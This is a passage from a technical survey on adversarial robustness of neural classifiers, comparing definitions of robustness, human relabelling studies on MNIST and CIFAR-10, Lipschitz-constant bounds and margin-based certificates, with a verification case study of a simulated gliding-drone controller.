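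Liu gives a formula for accuracy after the perturbation, AA* + (1 − A)(1 − A*), where A is the original accuracy and A* is the share of unchanged predictions. In this example the formula gives 58%. It holds for two classes if mistakes and changes are independent. Liu presents it as valid for any number of classes if each class is equally common among the labels and among the predictions, but this condition is too weak. A counterexample has three classes arranged in a circle, a classifier that always predicts the class after the correct one, and a perturbation that moves each prediction one step further. Every prediction is wrong before and after the perturbation, yet the formula gives an accuracy of 100%.

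### When the true label changes nearby

If the true label changes within N_ε(x), a classifier can be ε-robust at x and still be wrong at some points in the neighbourhood.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the prediction f(x′):

| f(x′) fails if it differs from | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Property that fails |
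|---|---|---|
| f(x), the prediction at x | Prediction change | ε-stability |
| y, the true label of x | Corrupted instance | ε-robustness |
| The true label of x′ | Error region | Correctness at every point of N_ε(x) |

All three definitions are equivalent if the classifier is correct at x and the true label is constant across the neighbourhood. If the label is constant but the classifier is wrong at x, the last two definitions are still equivalent.

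If the true label varies within the neighbourhood, ε-robustness at x and correctness throughout the neighbourhood can disagree. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the true label is "positive" for numbers above 0 and "negative" otherwise. Let x = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, so the neighbourhood runs from −0.2 to 0.4. A classifier that switches class at 0 makes no mistakes anywhere, but it is neither ε-stable nor ε-robust at x. A classifier that switches at −0.3 is both ε-stable and ε-robust at x, because it labels the whole neighbourhood "positive", but it is wrong from −0.2 to 0. A classifier that is right at every point of a neighbourhood is stable there if and only if the true label is constant there.

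*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so even a perfect classifier fails the fixed-label definition at every input if an attacker can flip one bit.

The definitions can also give very different results for ordinary learned rules. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer "yes" when every bit on a list is 1, and apply them to random strings of bits. If the learned rule lists k bits, changing its prediction takes about k/2 flips on average. A rule with 40 bits needs about 20 flips, so it seems very stable. But if the true rule lists only four bits, it takes at most five flips on average to reach a string that the learned rule labels wrongly.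 For instance, when the learned list includes the true one, setting the four bits to 1 usually changes the correct answer to "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". FIND-S, one of the standard learning algorithms they test, tends to produce rules that list too many bits.

Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. therefore prefer the error-region definition, although it requires the true label of every x′. The fixed-label definition is far easier to use because it requires only the label of x, which any test set includes, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that it relies on strong assumptions, such as a gap between the classes. If the neighbourhood grows to cover all possible inputs, the best classifier is constant under the fixed-label definition but is the true labelling under the error-region definition.

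Other proposals keep a neighbourhood but change the requirement inside it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts a perturbation as a consistent attack only if it leaves the true label unchanged, so the standard robust error is an upper bound on the error such attacks can cause. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) trains the predicted probabilities at x′ to match the true probabilities there instead of at x. This addresses the right problem, but in practice the true probabilities at x′ are no more available than the true labels.

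### How often people change their answer

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for points where the true label changes but the model's prediction does not, using MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original by up to ε in the ℓ∞ norm. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

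| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

They then tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at ε = 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is valid because it concerns the original test labels, but for many of the altered images those labels were no longer correct.

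These values of ε are very large. At ε = 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on images of both of two different digits. But the effect also appears at 0.3. Among the images that people relabelled at this value, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. The numbers of images are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, because the second network was trained to ignore changes of this size.

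Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed ε solves the problem, because a change that is small in the norm can matter more to people than a larger one. If ε is smaller than the smallest change that alters the true label, a classifier can be robust and still misclassify inputs after larger changes that people would ignore. If ε is larger, a robust classifier must keep the same prediction after at least one change that alters the true label.

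The evidence for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is less dramatic. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that its best model misclassified under a standard set of attacks. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of those (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the attacked model. The rest did not clearly show anything. Excluding all 727 raised the model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

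So the attacks turned roughly 3% of the test images into what looked like another class. This estimate is rough because the model was already wrong on about 630 images before the attack, and some of the invalid images may have been unclear from the start, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny. But the attacks were designed to fool the model, not to change the true label, so a search for changes that alter the label people give might find more cases. The fixed-label assumption is a good approximation at 8/255, but it causes noticeable error once a model's accuracy under attack is well above 70%.

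### How far apart the classes are

One defence of the fixed label is that natural images of different classes are far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and a subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet:

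| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few defective examples. For instance, SVHN contained the same image twice with different labels, so no classifier can label both copies correctly.

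If the classes are this far apart, a classifier can be correct and stable at every example. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that gives each point the class of the nearest example. Suppose that x is a cat and that every example of another class is more than 2r away. Any x′ within r of x is at most r from a cat and more than r from any example of another class, so the classifier labels it "cat". Their theorem also allows a distance of exactly 2r, but Leino and colleagues' result about stable points of different classes rules out that case. The datasets in the table are unaffected because their distances comfortably exceed 2ε.

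This result counters the claim that robustness and accuracy necessarily conflict on these datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, so the underlying distribution could contain closer pairs, although such pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets.

The distances between natural images also do not determine the true labels of the unnatural images between them. MNIST's training images are far enough apart for ε = 0.3, since 2ε = 0.6 is below the measured separation of 0.737. Yet at this ε, people relabelled 21% of the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' program. On CIFAR-10, the measured separation permits an ε of about 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. They suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits, because its images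 are all centred and cleaned up in the same way. Class separation therefore shows that a classifier can satisfy the fixed-label definition, but not that the fixed label is correct.

The existence of a robust classifier also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of classification problems in which every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and one learning algorithm reaches 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them. Yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between what is possible and what networks achieve to current training methods, but in this family no training method could close the gap without further information about the problem.

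Zhang and Sun dispute the premise that classes are separate. They argue that some images have no certain label, such as one that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They estimate this overlap between classes and calculate from it that no classifier can exceed a certified robust accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The calculation doesn't depend on any particular classifier, so the limit is hard to reconcile with the 75.28% accuracy under attack in Bunzel's comparison, unless the attacks missed many adversarial examples. Alternatively, the estimate may overstate the overlap. Each test image in a benchmark also has one fixed label, so uncertainty about what the photograph showed need not limit the score.

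### Neighbourhoods of different sizes

The distances in the table are minimums, and most images are much further from any image of another class. A single ε has to be small enough for the closest pair, so it requires too little stability elsewhere. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) instead proposes regions that vary from input to input. The region around x contains every point that is closer to x than to any natural input with the opposite label.

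Suppose the only natural inputs are the numbers 0, in the negative class, and 1 and 10, in the positive class. With a single ε, a classifier can be robust at all three only if ε is at most 0.5, since any larger neighbourhoods of 0 and 1 would overlap. With variable regions, the region around 0 contains every number below 0.5, the region around 1 every number above 0.5, and the region around 10 every number above 5. The region around 10 extends ten times as far towards 0 as a neighbourhood with ε = 0.5.

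The classifier half of Proposition 4.1 still holds for these regions. Its proof uses only the facts that the neighbourhood contains x and that y applies throughout it, so the region may have any shape. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest natural input is as accurate as the best possible classifier and keeps its prediction across every region. No equally accurate classifier can be stable on regions that are strictly larger around every input.

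Their method removes the conflict between accuracy and a fixed ε, but its labels for unnatural images still depend on the chosen distance, because each image gets the label of the nearest natural input. If that distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the method has the same mismatch with human judgement that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this mismatch is as hard as the classification problem. Such a distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every other image correctly.

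## Stability of a function as a local Lipschitz property

Jin and Rinard mention a way to prove ε-δ stability without checking every point of the neighbourhood. If f is differentiable and the norm of its gradient is at most δ/ε throughout N_ε(x), then f is ε-δ stable at x. They call this clear and give no proof. The proof is short, but it depends on how the gradient is measured, which they do not specify.

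### The gradient condition

The gradient ∇f(z) is the vector of slopes of f at z, one for each input coordinate. If the input moves from z by a small vector v, the output changes by approximately ∇f(z)·v, the sum of each slope times the change in its coordinate.

Take any point x′ in N_ε(x) and move from x to x′ in a straight line. Every point on the line is within ε of x, so the limit on the gradient applies all the way along. Adding up the small changes gives

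f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dt.

The dual norm bounds the product inside the integral. The dual norm of a gradient g, written ‖g‖_*, is the largest value of g·v among all vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. This is the fastest rate at which the output can change per unit of distance, so |g·v| ≤ ‖g‖_* × ‖v‖ for every v. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove this form of Hölder's inequality for any norm in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. Here ‖∇f‖_* is at most δ/ε and ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, so the product is at most δ in absolute value. The integral averages such products, so |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

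The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, because a change of size ε in ℓ∞ can move every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the output. The gradient of the earlier example, g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, is (3, −4) everywhere. Its ℓ2 norm is 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 7, which match the largest changes in g of 5ε under ℓ2 and 7ε under ℓ∞.

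Jin and Rinard do not say which norm they apply to the gradient, and the wrong choice makes the claim false. If the input can move by 0.1 in ℓ∞, measuring the gradient of g in ℓ2 gives δ = 0.5, although the output can change by 0.7. For a CIFAR-10 image, this mistake can understate δ by a factor of up to 55.

The condition has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, because a small gradient at x alone does not limit how much the function changes nearby. For example, 100t² has slope 0 at t = 0 but rises by 1 within a distance of 0.1.

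The gradient condition is also stricter than necessary. The function 0.01 sin(1000t) has slope 10 at t = 0, so for ε = 0.1 the condition guarantees stability only for δ ≥ 1. But the output never moves more than 0.01 from its value at 0, because each steep stretch is very short.

### Networks with kinks

Many networks do not have a gradient everywhere. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at 0, so it has no derivative there. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is continuous and piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network follows one linear formula in each. The gradient exists inside every region but usually not on the borders.

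The proof needs only a small change. The line segment from x to x′ crosses finitely many regions, and on each stretch the gradient of that region limits how much the output can change. Adding these limits gives the same bound as before. Part of the segment may run along a border, where there is no gradient, but the network is continuous, so its values there agree with the formula of either adjoining region. It is therefore enough to bound the gradient inside the regions.

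For functions in general, the usual replacement for the gradient is a set that Clarke introduced in 1975. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, explains that this set contains all limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0, the set is the interval from 0 to 1. Jordan and Dimakis use the version for functions with several outputs, which replaces the gradient with the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes.

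Kinks can also cause software to calculate the wrong slope. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), which equals t and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it calculates a slope of 2 at t = 0. However, Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every choice of weights in a ReLU network, the standard calculation returns an element of Clarke's set at every input.

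### Three conditions of decreasing strength

The gradient condition proves more than stability. The argument works for the line between any two points in the neighbourhood, including lines that do not start at x. With L = δ/ε, the condition therefore implies the strongest of these three properties:

- **Lipschitz on the neighbourhood:** |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b in N_ε(x).
- **Pointwise Lipschitz bound at x:** |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ in N_ε(x).
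- **ε-δ stability with δ = Lε:** |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Lε for every x′ in N_ε(x).

A function that is Lipschitz on the neighbourhood satisfies the pointwise bound, because x can be one of the two points in the Lipschitz condition. The pointwise bound implies stability because ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Each function below takes a single number t and is ε-δ stable at t = 0 with ε = 1 and δ = 1, so stability corresponds to L = 1. The other two properties can require a much larger L, or fail for every L.

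| f(t) | Smallest L for the pointwise bound at 0 | Smallest L on the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, 10t − 9) | 1 | 10 |
| t if t is rational, otherwise 0 | 1 | None |
| min(1, max(0, 10t)) | 10 | 10 |
| √∣t∣ | None | None |

The function f(t) = max(0, 10t − 9) is 0 until t = 0.9, then rises with slope 10 to reach 1 at t = 1. For t ≤ 1, f(t) is at most |t|, so the pointwise bound holds with L = 1. But f(0.9) and f(1) differ by 1 while their inputs differ by only 0.1, so f is not Lipschitz with constant 1.

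Wurm gives a more extreme example, the function equal to t when t is rational and 0 otherwise. It also satisfies the pointwise bound at 0 with L = 1. But irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close to any nonzero rational number, such as 0.5. The output therefore drops from 0.5 to 0 over an arbitrarily small distance, so no finite L works for every pair of points. No finite L works for every pair within any neighbourhood of 0 either.

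The function min(1, max(0, 10t)) rises from 0 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 0.1, while a pointwise bound at 0 with L = 1 would allow a change of only 0.1 over that distance. No constant L is large enough for √|t|, because the ratio of its output to the distance from 0 is 1/√|t|. This ratio is 10 at t = 0.01 and 1,000 at t = 0.000001, and it grows without bound as t approaches 0.

Casadio and colleagues call the pointwise bound Lipschitz robustness. They argue that a stable model can fail it for every L because, for any fixed L, a small enough distance violates the bound. This is right for √|t|, but not for the usual neural networks. When the distance shrinks, the change in the output normally shrinks too. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, each with a finite slope, so it satisfies the pointwise bound at every input for some L.

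That L may still be inconveniently large. Casadio and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, penalising violations of the pointwise bound, then checked the networks at the test images with the verification program Marabou. The networks were ε-δ stable at 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but satisfied the pointwise bound at none of them for the chosen L.

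### Stability at every radius

A pointwise Lipschitz bound with constant L holds on N_ε(x) if and only if f is r-(Lr) stable at x for every radius r from 0 to ε.

Suppose first that the pointwise bound holds. If x′ is within r of x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lr, so f is r-(Lr) stable.

Now suppose that f is r-(Lr) stable for every r up to ε. For any x′ in N_ε(x), let r = ‖x′ − x‖. Then x′ lies in N_r(x), so stability at radius r gives the pointwise bound |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Lr = L‖x′ − x‖.

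If the smallest possible δ is plotted against the radius r, a pointwise bound keeps the curve on or below the line δ = Lr from r = 0 to r = ε. Stability with the single pair ε and Lε limits only the curve's height at r = ε, so the curve can still be far above the line near r = 0.

ε-δ stability is therefore a Lipschitz property at one scale. For points at distance exactly ε from x, it requires the same as a pointwise bound with L = δ/ε. For closer points it requires less, and it allows steep climbs, kinks and even jumps as long as the total change stays within δ.

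Some of these differences disappear if the property holds at every input. Wurm notes that a function satisfying the pointwise bound with the same L at every input is Lipschitz everywhere, whatever the value of ε. The reason is that one can divide the line between two distant points into steps no longer than ε and add up the changes. Applying the same argument to a function that is ε-δ stable everywhere gives

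|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ (δ/ε)‖a − b‖ + δ.

This is a Lipschitz bound with an extra allowance of δ, which is necessary for functions whose output jumps. For example, rounding a number down to the nearest integer is ε-δ stable everywhere with ε = δ = 1, even though the output jumps by 1 between 0.999 and 1.

### What "local Lipschitz constant" means

Papers use the term "local Lipschitz constant" for two different numbers. Jordan and Dimakis mean the smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz bound for every pair of points in a region. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares each point only with one chosen input, so its constant is the smallest L that satisfies the pointwise bound.

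A single ReLU shows how the two constants differ. Let the input start at −1 and move by up to ε = 3, so that it ranges from −4 to 2. The output is 0 at −1 and rises to 2 when the input is 2, so the pointwise constant is 2/3. The constant for pairs of points is 1, since the output rises one for one with the input between 0 and 2. Multiplying by ε gives δ = 2 from the pointwise constant, which is exactly the largest change in the output, and δ = 3 from the constant for pairs.

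A bound for all pairs thus proves stability, but may overestimate δ. It is popular partly because it has a convenient formula. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the smallest such bound equals the largest norm of any Jacobian in the region, using Clarke's generalized Jacobian where the function is not differentiable. They state this for any open set, but the set must also be convex. For example, a function that is 0 on one open interval and 1 on a separate one has zero derivative on both, but the smallest bound is positive because its values differ between them. An ε-neighbourhood is convex, so the formula applies there.

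Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing the local Lipschitz constant with the standard mathematical notion of local Lipschitz continuity. A function is locally Lipschitz continuous if every point has a neighbourhood, however small, on which the function has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Every ReLU network has this property, so it does not help to show that a particular network is stable for a useful ε and δ.

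### Multiplying the layer norms

The simplest way to find a valid L is to bound how much each layer of the network can increase distances, then multiply the bounds. If one layer increases distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, together they increase them by a factor of at most 12. In ℓ2, the bound for a layer of weighted sums is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so its factor is 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the entire input space, and so for every neighbourhood.

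This bound can be far too large. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which it was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰, and they identify several causes.

One reason the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can exceed the network's true constant is that some neurons never activate. Let y = ReLU(1000t) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Each layer has Lipschitz constant 1000, so the product is a million. But y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

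The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also overestimate the network's constant because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and after a ReLU the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the whole network is equivalent to applying ReLU to each input, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

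The biases (the constants added before each ReLU) also matter because they determine where each neuron is steep. If two neurons are steep in different places, their slopes never add up. A bound computed from the layer norms does not depend on the biases, so it must allow for the case where the slopes do add up.

Rescaling the weights can reduce the second kind of error without changing the function. Since ReLU(λt) = λReLU(t) for any positive λ, one can divide a neuron's incoming weights by λ and multiply its outgoing weights by λ. In the example with stretched directions, the right choice of λ for each neuron reduces the product from 100 to 1. Kuang and colleagues note that any ReLU network can also be rewritten to make its product arbitrarily large.

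They tried this on a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST digits. The plain product was 26.78. Searching for good values of λ lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. So the product can be a reasonable starting point for a small network. Kuang and colleagues also show that it can work well if training keeps it small from the start.

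Another weakness of the product is that it is the same at every input, however it is rescaled, even though a network may be almost flat around one image and steep around another.

### Exact constants

Jordan and Dimakis published the first method that provably finds the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a region, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, the network is linear and its gradient is easy to calculate. Their method, LipMIP, represents each ReLU by a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and adds constraints to exclude combinations that don't occur in the region. It then finds the largest gradient norm with a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over both whole and fractional numbers.

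Having the exact answer let them measure the errors of other methods. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, and examined ℓ∞ neighbourhoods with ε = 0.1:

| Method | Kind of estimate | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients | No guarantee | −37% | 21 s |
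| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 69 s |
| LipLP, which lets LipMIP's 0–1 variables take fractional values | Upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s |
| FastLip, which bounds the gradient layer by layer | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming | Upper bound | +114% | 21 s |
| Product of layer norms, converted to ℓ∞ | Upper bound | +213% | Under 0.001 s |

Only an exact value or an upper bound can prove stability. An estimate that is 42% too low gives a δ that is 42% too low, and the change in output may well exceed it somewhere in the neighbourhood. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that CLEVER scales well but provides no formal certificate. CLEVER can also overestimate. On networks trained with artificial data, it was 28% too high on average, while the product of layer norms was almost 1,000% too high.

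Exact methods remain slow because computing the constant is NP-hard. LipMIP took over a minute for networks with only 60 hidden neurons. Splittgerber's later method, ExLipBaB, extends exact computation to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, and to all the ℓp norms. It repeatedly splits the region into smaller parts, discards those that cannot contain the steepest piece, and stops when it has found that piece. A user can stop it early and still get valid upper and lower bounds on the constant.

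Another approach is to compute an upper bound and then test whether it is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) do this with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices. The calculation is too large for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input.

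### Bounds that use the neighbourhood

For larger networks, the most useful recent progress has come from upper bounds that account for the neighbourhood. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) presents a method for ℓ2 neighbourhoods in fully connected networks. The method goes through the layers in order and calculates the range of values each neuron can receive as the input varies over the neighbourhood. A ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if its input stays positive and 0 if its input stays negative, so the slope is uncertain only for neurons whose input might change sign.

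The method uses these slopes in a small optimisation problem for each layer, so the running time grows in proportion to the network's depth. When the neighbourhood shrinks, fewer neurons can change sign and the bound gets tighter.

The improvement can be very large. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, for which the product of the layer norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰. When they reduced the radius of the neighbourhood from 5 to 1/3125, their bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015, the norm of the gradient at the centre. No valid L can be smaller than that norm, so the bound was close to the best possible.

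This example overstates the advantage of local methods, because a network with a gradient of 0.0015 is almost constant near that input. A test on trained networks is more informative. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients, the product of the layer norms was 236. Replacing this product with the local bounds increased the radius within which the predicted class provably stays the same, on average to about six times its previous size. This gain is substantial, but far smaller than the many orders of magnitude in the earlier example.

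An ℓ2 bound is also not straightforward to apply to an ℓ∞ neighbourhood. For ε = 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, L has to be valid up to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which gives a δ of about 1.74L. Even with an L of 1, which is low for an ordinary network, the bound still allows the output to change by about 1.74.

### A controller for a gliding drone

Proving ε-δ stability for one pair of ε and δ does not require finding L. A verification program can instead search the neighbourhood for a point where the output changes by more than δ. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a network whose output is a physical quantity, so there is no class to preserve.

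The drone is a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber, and exists only in simulation. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and is meant to glide along a straight sloping line. Every half second, the network receives six numbers describing the drone's position, pitch and motion, and outputs how far to shift the mass. Kessler and colleagues trained the network to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 decisions from each of nine simulated flights. They trained a second network in the same way but with an added penalty. For each training input, they searched for a nearby input that changed the output a lot, and the penalty was the highest resulting value of L.

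The paper aimed to verify the pointwise Lipschitz bound around each training input, but its tools could not include the distance between the two inputs in the formula. It instead checked that the output changes by at most L*/ε when each input value changes by at most ε, where L* is the chosen constant. The paper acknowledges that this is ordinary ε-δ stability, with δ = L*/ε.

This tolerance is far too loose for the original purpose. A pointwise bound with constant L* implies stability with δ = L* × ε, so dividing by ε instead increases the tolerance by a factor of 1/ε². With L* = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the verifier allowed the output to change by 1, while the Lipschitz bound would allow only 0.0001. Kessler and colleagues are right that, for these small values of ε, any violation of their property also violates the Lipschitz bound. But a network can easily pass their test and still violate the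 bound by a wide margin.

They tried 16 combinations of ε and L*. In ten of them δ was at least 1, and both networks passed at every input tested. They had scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1. If the output has the same scale, then a change of 1 covers its whole range and these ten results say very little. The other six were more demanding:

| ε | δ | Stable inputs, ordinary network | Stable inputs, network trained with the penalty |
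|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Timed out | 0% |

The penalty seems to have helped a little, but the figures for the ordinary network are inconsistent. With δ unchanged, a smaller ε cannot lower the share of stable inputs, so the 96.1% in the top row should be at least 98.5%. The most likely explanation is that the percentages cover different sets of inputs. Kessler and colleagues left a result blank only if the verifier timed out before finishing 100 inputs, so some of the reported runs may also be incomplete. Differences of two or three percentage points between the networks are therefore not good evidence that one is more stable.

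Stability also does not establish that the controller steers correctly, so Kessler and colleagues checked this separately. For example, the network should always pitch the drone down when it is far enough above the target line. They could prove this only for heights of at least 46 above the line with the ordinary network, and at least 30 with the network trained with the penalty. In their data, the drone's horizontal position ranges only from about 0.5 to 42 in the same units, and they concede that such loose guarantees are useless in practice.

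A different tool, CORA, calculates every path the drone could take from a set of starting points. Using a narrow range of starting heights and fixed values for everything else, Kessler and colleagues showed that the network trained with the penalty brings the drone within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but they could not show this for the ordinary network. They caution that part of the difference may come from how well each network learned to imitate the original controller.

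## From stable scores to a stable class

A limit on how far a drone controller's output can move is useful in itself, because we care about the output directly. A classifier's scores matter only because they determine the class, so to guarantee that the class stays the same, we have to compare the limit on how far the scores can move with the margin, which is the gap between the largest score and the second largest.

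### Why the bound applies to the scores

The classifier itself can satisfy a Lipschitz bound only if it is constant or its input space falls into separate pieces. Otherwise, we can't use the simpler approach of bounding it directly.

If a classifier gives different classes to a and b, and every point on the line between them is a possible input, then the midpoint must differ in class from a or from b. One half of the line therefore has endpoints in different classes, and it can be halved again in the same way. After 20 rounds, the endpoints still have different classes but are about a million times closer together than a and b. If two different labels are a distance of 1 apart, the ratio of output change to input distance has grown about a millionfold and doubles with every further round, so no Lipschitz constant L is large enough. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist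 for classification problems?*, state the result for any connected input space. A non-constant classifier on such a space must be discontinuous somewhere, so it cannot be Lipschitz.

When the classes do lie in separate pieces, a finite L exists but is not very informative. Liu and Hansen take the numbers from −1 to 1, remove those within η of 0, and label the negative numbers 0 and the positive ones 1. The closest points with different labels are 2η apart, so L is 1/(2η), or 50 for η = 0.01. Changing the labels to 0 and 1,000 raises L to 50,000, although the classification problem is the same.

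Scores have neither problem, because they can vary continuously while the class jumps.

### How much margin is enough

Let c be the class with the largest score at x, and suppose that no score changes by more than δ anywhere in N_ε(x). In other words, the score function is ε-δ stable at x, with the ℓ∞ norm measuring its output. In the worst case, the score of c falls by δ while the score of a rival class j rises by δ. So for every x′ in the neighbourhood,

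F_c(x′) − F_j(x′) ≥ F_c(x) − F_j(x) − 2δ.

If the margin at x is above 2δ, the right-hand side is positive for every other class, so c still has the largest score and the classifier is ε-stable at x.

In the earlier example of a cat picture, the margin was 0.9 and two scores moved by 0.5. Twice 0.5 is more than 0.9, so the condition did not guarantee that the prediction would stay the same, and it changed to "dog". If no score could have moved by more than 0.44, the prediction would have stayed "cat".

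A smaller margin, anything above √2·δ, is enough to keep the class if the whole vector of scores moves by at most δ in the ℓ2 norm. If the score of c falls by s and a rival's score rises by t, the gap between them shrinks by s + t, and s² + t² is at most δ². The sum is largest when s and t both equal δ/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·δ.

LeanDojo's *Robustness verification proofs* include a version of the margin condition and the step from a Lipschitz bound to robustness. They are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

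Neither condition is necessary for a stable class. If all the scores rise by 5, the class does not change, but δ must be at least 5. A classifier can therefore be ε-stable at x even though its scores are not ε-δ stable for any useful δ.

### Turning the margin into a radius

Suppose the score function is Lipschitz with constant L, with ℓ2 measuring both inputs and scores. Moving the input by a distance r then moves the score vector by at most Lr, so the class stays the same as long as √2·L·r is below the margin. This gives a certificate:

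r < margin / (√2·L).

For scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 with L = 1, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. At a distance of 0.4, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 0.57, which leaves at least 0.03. The third class does not affect the result, since closing its gap of 0.9 to the top class would take a distance of at least 0.64.

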